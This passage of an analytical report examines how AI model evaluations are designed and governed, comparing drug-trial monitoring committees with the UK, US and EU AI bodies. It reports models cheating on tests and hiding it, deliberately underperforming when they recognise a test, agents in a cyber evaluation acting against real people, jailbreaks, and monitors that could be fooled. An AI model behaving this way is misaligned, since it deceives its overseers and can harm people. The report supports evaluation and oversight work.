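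The charity's worry about public confidence is harder to dismiss. The difference between 79% and 74% would hardly have changed anyone's decision to get vaccinated, but a government warning about misleading data might have. CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reported that Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, still thought the vaccine was probably very good. But a committee has little purpose if it lets a sponsor choose the more flattering of two datasets. The committee could have avoided much of the damage if the sponsor had been required to show it the announcement first.

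The two sides disagreed about which findings the public should hear, not about whether the vaccine was acceptable. The institute's statement left that decision to the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A body that gives no verdict can have the same dispute with a developer. This one ended within three days because the committee had seen the data, a public institute was willing to speak, and a further count was already due. AstraZeneca never obtained US authorization for the vaccine, and dropped its plans to seek approval in 2022.

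### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The FDA also consults advisory committees, which differ from data monitoring committees. Advisory committees are panels of outside experts who meet in public, usually after a company has finished its trials, and vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA doesn't have to follow these votes.

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's actions, which matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. The FDA approved the product after 97% of votes in favour, but withheld approval after only 67% of votes against. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019)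 found that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015. It was stricter than the committee in about three quarters of those cases, whereas most disagreements in the 2023 study came from the FDA being more lenient.

The studies cover different years and partly different kinds of decision. Daval and colleagues also counted what had happened by November 2022, so some companies had years to return with better evidence after a refusal. In both counts, the regulator usually follows its advisers but doesn't treat their votes as binding.

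The FDA usually follows its advisory committees, and aducanumab is the best-known exception. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 advisers rejected the one positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. Because the votes were public, everyone could see that the agency had overruled its advisers and demand its reasons. Researchers can't easily count how often data monitoring committees are overruled, because their recommendations mostly stay private.

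### What would work for AI without a drug regulator

A committee like this could sit between an AI developer and an evaluator's data, but it would lack four things that drug trials provide.

Clinical trials have an agreed endpoint, such as the number of deaths or infections, that decides whether the treatment worked. AI evaluators can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so they measure substitutes such as performance on hacking challenges. Substitutes can be badly misleading. In the heart trial, the drugs improved patients' heartbeats but increased deaths. Similarly, a model that scores better on a test for deception may have become more honest, or better at recognising the test.

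The protocol and the drug also stay fixed during a clinical trial. During an AI assessment, the developer may change its model several times, and the evaluator may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The O'Brien–Fleming limits assume that each interim analysis adds data about the same treatment, so an evaluator can't apply them unchanged to a series of changing models. The evaluator could ask the developer to freeze one version, but the results might then be a poor guide to the version the public gets.

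AI evaluators can use control groups for some questions. To find out whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack, researchers can give it to half of a group of volunteers and let the other half use only the internet. They can also compare a new model with an old one. But they can't count how many cyberattacks would have happened without the model, and they have no control group for testing whether a model would resist its developer's control.

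The lack of a regulator probably matters most. The developer would not need later approval, so an AI committee that recommended stopping would have to rely on the developer's promises, its own reputation and, if its terms allowed, publicity.

The charter does not depend on any of these four supports. Before an assessment begins, the developer and the evaluator could agree in writing on the questions, the data, the possible recommendations and how soon the developer must respond. Advarra advises trial sponsors to state in the charter what happens if they disagree with the committee and how they will document their reasons. This would be at least as useful in AI, where no outside authority steps in if the document doesn't cover a situation.

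An advance stopping rule partly carries over to AI evaluation. It needs a measurable result, but not a control group or a regulator. For the maintenance agent, 150 clean runs would support a 2% limit on failures, because an agent that fails 2% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer can retry with a fresh batch of jobs after each failure, up to five attempts in all, that chance rises to about 22% even if the agent hasn't really improved. To bring it back to 5%, each attempt would need about 227 clean runs. The parties therefore have to fix the number of attempts beforehand, and the report should list them all.

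An AI evaluator can also have private access to data, but this gives it less of an advantage than it gives a trial committee. In a blinded trial, the committee knows how the drug is doing and the sponsor doesn't, which gives the committee much of its authority. An AI developer can see everything its evaluator sees, and usually more. The evaluator could gain some of the committee's advantage by keeping its test tasks secret, as NIST does, and returning only the results the developer needs to make a decision.

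Secrecy in a trial is also temporary. ICH generally expects sponsors to publish the results after the trial, and the FDA can ask for the committee's records, so others can eventually check whether "continue as designed" was sound advice. An AI committee that worked in private would need a similar deadline for releasing the evidence, or the public would have to take its recommendations on trust indefinitely.

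## What government AI institutes test and what they decline to conclude

Unlike a drug trial's monitoring committee, most government AI institutes cannot rely on a regulator that must later approve the product. The British and US institutes test models that companies agree to share, and neither can stop a release. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers over developers, but they are new. The table compares the three bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

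| Question | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the science department, with no power over companies | Part of NIST, with no power over companies | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act |
| Choice of models | Those likely to match or beat the best existing ones | US models that companies offer, and Chinese models it selects | Mainly those above a legal threshold for training computation |
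| Access | By agreement, often before release | By agreement for US models | Can demand documents and access, and the Commission can fine a refusal |
| Publications | Selected evaluations, research and trends | Selected evaluations, several of them of Chinese models | Guidelines and a Code of Practice for developers |
| Who acts on the findings | Developers and ministers | Developers, federal agencies and buyers | The Commission itself |

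### The UK institute's findings and its wider warnings

Ministers gave the British institute little power to act on its findings when they created it in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a body that is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system as "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. Companies would share information voluntarily. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, so its findings were primarily for the government. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

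In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It used training computation as a rough guide to which models these were, and admitted that this could miss other risky systems. It also began to define capability thresholds and hoped to specify in advance which test results would cross them. Publishing such thresholds would bring it closer to giving verdicts.

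So far, the institute's published evaluations mostly stop at interpreted findings. In a 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Only Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it before. No model, including GPT-5.5, had completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that ordinary users might not have access to the abilities it measured.

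With only ten attempts, the true success rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The result shows that the model can sometimes take over a weakly defended network, but not how many criminals would try or whether OpenAI should have released the model.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, pools two years of such tests. Models completed about half of the cyber tasks that the institute rates as apprentice level, up from less than a tenth in late 2023. The testers also found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. These techniques defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, but finding them took about 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. Readers could conclude that no frontier model has adequate safeguards or that safeguards are improving quickly, but the institute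 did not say whether the protection was good enough.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models in one study cheated on cyber tasks and that most did not admit it when asked. This matters for the institute's other work too, because a model that cheats can score higher than its abilities warrant.

The AI Security Institute does draw practical conclusions from its results. It compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps by closed ones.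 But it concluded that defenders had "a short window to prepare", in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026). This advice to defenders does not address whether any particular release was acceptable.

The institute went further in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the passages Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. The institute wrote that, if development continues as it is, AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to supervise and control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the institute also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

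This is a serious risk judgment, but it concerns the direction of the whole field, so no particular company has to answer for it. The institute may find it easier to make than a judgment on one model, because it doesn't name a developer whose cooperation the institute needs for the next test. The institute could also defend the difference on scientific grounds, since the evidence that control methods are weak comes from many models, while the evidence about any one model may come from a few weeks of testing.

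### Who acts on the British findings

Developers can act on a finding before the public hears of it. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The institute didn't need a verdict or legal power to get these fixes. But they also served OpenAI's interests, so the case doesn't show what would happen if the institute found a problem that would take six months to fix.

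Ministers use the findings differently. On the day he published the letter, Burnham proposed four principles for international talks, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. The AI Security Institute also says it wants to help establish good technical practice that could later inform formal standards, though *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". If standards bodies adopt its advice, however, the institute will have helped write the criteria that others use to give verdicts.

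The institute's access to models remains fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute can't compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading US developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, which is longer than a light round of automated testing takes by the institute's estimates. A similar interruption just before a release could therefore leave no time for testing.

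The institute has also had to decide what risk is acceptable in its own tests, a decision it couldn't leave to someone else. In August it reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to imitate an attacker's tools. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had better controls. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of test runs and tighter limits on internet access. With these in place, the institute resumed most evaluations around the end of September.

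### The US centre's changing mandate

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It is part of NIST, the measurement agency that tests face recognition software. Like NIST, it has no authority to license products or order them off the market.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists its priorities as "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, along with foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick also told it to defend US interests against burdensome regulation abroad. FedScoop judged that its main role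 was more or less unchanged, because it would still evaluate models and act as the industry's main contact in government.

Under its mandate, CAISI must both look for dangers in US models and protect their developers from foreign rules. These tasks can conflict. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a leading US model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding as a reason to restrict the model. Outsiders therefore have more reason to want CAISI's full results than they would if it only did measurements, though this doesn't mean that CAISI would hide a flaw.

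The US government has since given the most sensitive decisions to other agencies. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified process to test how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not name CAISI, but it lists the head of NIST among those to consult.

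The designation records only that a model's abilities exceed a classified limit, though it resembles a verdict because a model is either covered or not. The order prohibits using the designation to create a compulsory licence. Scientific American nevertheless called the order a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The public can't check where the limit lies or how close a model came to it, so a process steward that published its scores would tell people more than the designation does.

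In the autumn, President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with the large AI companies, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). On 29 September he signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The British institute now refers to a US partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. In early October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). CAISI still has a testing role, but it is one of several federal bodies with a claim to responsibility for AI.

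### Whether the comparisons with Chinese models are verdicts

CAISI's most prominent publications compare Chinese models with US ones. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The table gives some of the main results.

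| Measure | Chinese model | US models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 8% |
| Agents obeying malicious instructions planted to hijack them | 12 times the US rate (DeepSeek R1-0528) | – |
| Score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack | 32.2% (Kimi K3) | 76.2% |
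| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 (Kimi K3) | 20 of 41, on average |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack, on average | 17 (Kimi K3) | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. Both institutes were cautious about the results. NIST called them preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks, and said that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run.

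The ExploitBench gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the individual counts are less precise than they look. If the 41 tasks were a random sample of similar ones, a model that could take full control in 7% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of scoring zero on these 41. Kimi K3 also finished the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the network as deliberately vulnerable and reports that the testers had given the model initial access to it. GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulation in two of ten attempts, which is too small a difference to separate the two models on that measure.

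None of these numbers amounts to a verdict unless the reader has a limit to compare it with. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) could have the same headline whether both models were safe enough to release or neither was. But a comparison can be enough for someone choosing between two products. A federal agency that needs one model and cares mainly about resistance to jailbreaks would need little further advice after reading 94% and 8%.

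The framing of results can also add a judgment that the measurements don't contain. CAISI announced its DeepSeek results under a title that included "shortcomings and risks", and Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI treated DeepSeek's weaker performance on cyber tasks as a shortcoming. Ten months later, the joint assessment used cyber tasks to measure how dangerous Kimi K3 might be, so a lower score suggested less danger. Because a low hacking score can count against a model in one report and in its favour in another, a careful institute would say whether it is assessing capability or danger before it gives the score.

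The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do. This is a fair way to compare abilities, but customers of the US companies get versions with the safeguards on. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, and people who run a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. The ranking of abilities therefore doesn't show which model is riskier, since a criminal might get more practical help from Kimi K3 even though it is weaker.

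NIST's face recognition programme names every developer next to its error rates. CAISI's publications on Chinese models don't give the same breakdown of the US industry. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, reports an average for "leading" US models, which hides any differences among them. A buyer can learn that Kimi K3 trails the group, but not which US model is the most dangerous if misused. CAISI may have good reasons for this, since companies might share fewer unreleased models if it published a ranking. But its choice of what to publish favours the companies that cooperate with it.

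### The European AI Office's powers

The European AI Office works within the European Commission and supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The developer must also test the model, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents.

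The Act then gives the Commission a series of powers, which the office exercises on its behalf or helps it to use:

- It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
- It can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
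- It can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed these enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. At the start of December 2026, the powers were only four months old. The Commission can request documents or hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a developer without announcing it, and the Act protects trade secrets, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how much the Commission uses these early-stage powers. It is therefore too early to say whether the threat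 of a recall changes what developers do.

Even in Europe, the developer makes the first risk judgment. Developers that sign the Code of Practice set their own criteria for accepting systemic risks, decide whether their model meets them and send the office a report. They can release the model without waiting for approval. If the office disagrees, it has to find and show a problem with the report or the model, often after the public has begun using the model, and then use its powers. It has more influence than its British and US counterparts because it can issue an order to a developer that ignores its findings.

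The European arrangement weakens one argument for keeping testing and verdicts apart, which is that developers may share less with a body that can punish them. That is a real problem for an institute that depends on their goodwill, but a smaller one for an office that can demand the information and fine a company for withholding it. The office still has to know what to ask for, because a developer can leave out a lot by answering only the exact question.

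### How "tested by" comes to mean "approved by"

People can infer a verdict from an institute's testing even when the institute gives none. In October 2024 Anthropic announced an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and mentioned that the British and US institutes had jointly tested it before release, but did not give their results. The institutes published those results four weeks later and reported that publicly known jailbreaks had defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most of the US tests. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but a customer who read only the announcement would probably have thought better of the safeguards than one who read the test report.

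The business publication Raconteur suggests that corporate buyers may at first have found the British institute's work reassuring because it gave them an easy way to tell which models had been through government-led testing. The article warns buyers that the institute doesn't assess how a model will behave in their particular company and that they remain responsible for how they use it. But it also says the institute can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp, which the institute doesn't offer, so the article repeats part of the misunderstanding it was written to correct. One article can't show how many buyers make this mistake or whether it changes what they buy.

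The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, made a broader criticism six months after the British institute opened. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), it argued that the UK approach was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. Dozens of interviews with people who work on evaluations had led it to three objections to the tests themselves:

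- Developers can game them, for example by training a model on the test questions or choosing the tests that suit it.
- Small changes to a model can alter its behaviour, so results for one version may say little about the version that reaches the public.
- Safety depends on where and how people use a product, so tests of a general-purpose model can't show that an app built on it is safe.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected to the voluntary arrangement. At the time, three of the four leading developers had reportedly not given the government institute the early access it requested to their newest models. When developers did give access, testers could usually only send the model questions and could not inspect its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted Parliament to give the government institute and other regulators the power to demand models, data and documents, and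 to block unsafe releases. It considered testing meaningful only if a regulator could keep a product off the market.

That October, the British institute described the science as too "nascent" for evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but argued that independent tests could still check companies' claims, help companies improve their safeguards and keep governments informed. It had taken a similar view of the science in its first published account of its approach to evaluations.

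The British institute and its critics both think that tests can't establish that a model is safe. A later Ada Lovelace report reached the same conclusion, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, and recommended using evaluations alongside other tools. In the meantime, the British institute favors reporting what it can measure, while its critics want somebody to have the power to reject a model.

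Later events have weakened some of this criticism. By 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, and CEPA quotes a recent Ada Lovelace assessment that calls its work "world-leading". The GPT-5 fixes show that tests can be useful even if the tester cannot block releases, so "meaningless" was too strong. But the interruption of access in September 2026 supports the original complaint about a voluntary system, and the objection about different versions and uses still applies.

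That the science is immature is a good reason not to certify a model as safe, but a weaker reason never to call one unacceptable. A single jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon proves that a safeguard has failed, while a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it works. An institute could therefore object to a release because of such a jailbreak without claiming to know that any other model was safe. It would still have to decide how serious a failure justifies an objection, but that is easier in extreme cases than in close ones.

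The drawback is that if an institute sometimes objects, its silence becomes more significant. Once it had publicly opposed one release, developers could present every later test without an objection as a pass, and buyers would have more reason to believe them than they do now. After each such test, the institute would need to say either that it had looked for grounds to object and found none, or that it had lacked the time or access to look properly. Without the second option, a developer could benefit from handing over its model late.

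Companies have long overstated what certificates mean, so certifiers have rules for how customers may use their marks. An AI institute could similarly ask developers to agree, as a condition of testing, that any announcement or documentation mentioning the test will state which version the institute examined, for how long, and what the main findings were, or link to a summary the institute has approved. The British and US institutes would have to negotiate for this, because developers can decline the test.

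## Who designs the tests of AI models

Once a developer agrees to let an outside institute test its model, the institute can influence the verdict by designing the test, even if it leaves the verdict to others. It has much less influence if it only runs or reviews tests that the developer designed.

### Six choices that move a result

The designer has to choose which threat to test. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Tests of the released version show what an ordinary user could get from it. But OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) points out that determined attackers may retrain such a model to stop it refusing or to make it better at causing harm. A model that refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests looks harmless in a test of ordinary use, but a retrained copy might answer most of them. OpenAI tested both the released version and a retrained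 one, but it assumed an attacker with limited resources, so the tests did not cover a biology company that retrained the model heavily and published the result.

The form of the questions also affects the score. A model that knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions scores 40% if it must write out its answers, but about 55% if it can pick from four options, because it will guess about 15 of the other 60 correctly. The scoring method matters as well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance on software tasks drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

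The designer also decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's full ability. Suppose the model refuses 30 of 100 questions and gets 56 of the other 70 right, so it scores 56%. If the testers train the refusals away and the model does equally well on those 30, it scores 80%. If the threshold is 63%, the extra effort moves the model from below it to above it.

The number of attempts can make an even bigger difference. In the hacking challenges described in OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, testers ran each challenge 16 times and reported "pass@12", the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. For a challenge that a model solves one time in ten, pass@12 is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 10% figure when the attacker has only one chance.

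Test designers often compare models with people, so they must choose which people. On a set of biology questions that OpenAI built with the firm Gryphon Scientific, every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score. OpenAI could accurately have reported either that its models did better than most experts or that they fell short of expert consensus.

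METR compares models with people by measuring each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. To calculate the human time, METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, also accounted for people who failed and got time horizons 28% to 47% longer.

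Finally, somebody decides which result would be worrying. According to METR's figures, quoted by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 25 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 would therefore exceed a one-hour threshold only if the threshold were set at the 50% success rate. Many developers avoid setting numerical thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

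### What METR could change in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI made these choices for gpt-oss and then asked outsiders to review them. It explained that the retraining took so many resources that it preferred not to have assessors repeat similar work. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, read a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, and then met the researchers. OpenAI had specified in advance that recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or the effort to draw out dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's weights.

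| Subject of METR's recommendations | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

METR's figures add up to 8 of 17 recommendations, while OpenAI counted 9, perhaps because METR classed one as only partly addressed. OpenAI fully implemented five of the six recommendations that METR had marked as most urgent.

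The review improved the measurements. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. An early version of the test had overstated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also gave the retrained model practice on protocols with deliberate errors, which made the test a better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

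OpenAI rejected some other advice from its outside reviewers, including a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it is an imperfect guide to real troubleshooting. OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a major gap. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so this test could determine whether o3 counted as dangerous. It would if beating the experts on three evaluations was enough, but not if all four were required.

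METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for "High" capability, the level at issue in these tests. OpenAI first described a holistic process and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level. METR therefore had some control over how OpenAI measured the model but almost none over which results would count as High.

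### Private questions and public software

An evaluator that designs its own tests can choose threats the developer would rather not examine, and it can keep the questions secret. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, shares some of its tasks with nobody and compares scores on these with scores on the rest. A model that gets 80% on the shared tasks and 60% on equally hard secret ones has probably trained on the shared tasks or something close to them. SecureBio also adds "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text that help it detect leaks of its questions. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't work out which tasks to practise. NIST, which already keeps its face recognition images secret, launched a programme in 2026 to test AI models on unpublished data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance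 on Blind Test Data*.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from practising on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers can buy large numbers of tasks of the kinds METR uses, such as hacking challenges, and may do so for commercial reasons without thinking of METR. At the time, METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models, so two more successes could raise a score from 7 out of 14 (50%) to 9 out of 14 (64%).

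The AI Security Institute made Inspect, free software for running tests. Inspect gives a model tasks and tools, records what the model does and scores the result. Anyone can use it and the public tests written for it, so a second evaluator can repeat a test under the same conditions. METR moved its time-horizon tasks to Inspect in January 2026 and attributed a small share of the change in scores that followed to the new software (METR, 2026). When evaluators use different software, differences like this can be mistaken for differences between models.

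| Arrangement | Relevance | Secrecy | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer designs, outsider reviews | Can fit the model closely, but the developer picks the threats | Hazardous details stay inside the company, and so may the thresholds | Weak, because the developer knows every question |
| Evaluator designs and keeps the questions private | Can cover threats the developer ignores, but needs expertise in each | Strong, but outsiders can't check for bad questions | Good against memorised answers, weaker against practice on similar tasks |
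| Shared public suite | Makes models comparable, but may not fit a new danger | None, so it can't include hazardous material | Weak, because developers can train on the questions |

An evaluator can also run private questions in public software, so that others can check the method without seeing the answers. This is probably the best starting point for a process steward, though somebody independent should still inspect a sample of the questions. A steward would also do well to ask the developer how to get the best performance from its model, without giving the developer a say in which dangers to test.

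### When models outgrow the test

A test doesn't show differences between models if they all pass or all fail. OpenAI stopped reporting results on high-school hacking challenges because the challenges had become too easy to reveal anything about cyber risk. Its gpt-oss card also describes five simulated network attacks that no model could complete, even with hints.

Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can't do in order to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR had to enlarge its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. By March, the next model, Opus 4.6, had nearly exhausted the larger suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026)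 gave Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, such as designing evaluations for METR's own use. METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations good enough to use, though Opus 5.5 came close. There are still too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them.

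Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. If an evaluator pays three experts $100 an hour each to attempt a task, an eight-hour task costs $2,400 and a 40-hour task costs $12,000. If the tasks have to double in length every 3.6 months to keep up with the models, the cost per task rises about tenfold in a year. The experts also need longer to finish, and the developer may release another model before they do. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates.

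With these estimates, the trend in models' time horizons is more reliable than the level. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a consistent error in the human times could more than double or halve a model's horizon, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. A threshold depends on the level, so poor estimates are a bigger problem for a body that gives verdicts than for one that reports how fast models are improving. The trend still needs careful interpretation, because equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

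A steward therefore has to replace tasks before models solve nearly all of them, and run the old and new suites on some of the same models so that readers can compare results. It must also say when it can't put an upper limit on a model's abilities. This takes steady funding. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work, which include capability tests, could use around $5 million in 2026.

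### When models recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or deliberately do worse to hide what it can do. In the water-utility case, a model able to solve 29 of the 40 challenges could stay below the threshold of 25 by failing five on purpose, and harder tasks would not reveal that it had done so.

METR (2026) has built automated monitors to look for deliberate underperformance and cheating. When it tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that its results weren't misleading. But a steward that uses this method needs access to the model's reasoning and has to take some of the developer's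 answers on trust. For example, if the developer had trained the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, that reasoning would be poor evidence of what the model was doing.

The monitors also need testing. METR published a dataset of behaviour that can undermine evaluations, and the AI Security Institute has used it to check how reliably different monitors detect such behaviour. When monitors find cheating, the steward must decide how to score it. If the model reached 29 by looking up six of the hidden answers, its score without those six is 23, which is below the threshold.

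More realistic tests would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they take longer to build and can be dangerous, as the UK institute found when agents in its cyber tests acted against real people. A steward that wants realistic tests also has to pay for close supervision.

### Standards for reports and for evaluators

Readers can allow for a designer's choices only if they know about them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks a report to disclose:

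- the threat, an example question, and which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability
- the number and type of questions and how the testers graded the answers
- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on and how the testers drew out its abilities
- the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions
- how the human baseline was set, or why there is none
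- the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements

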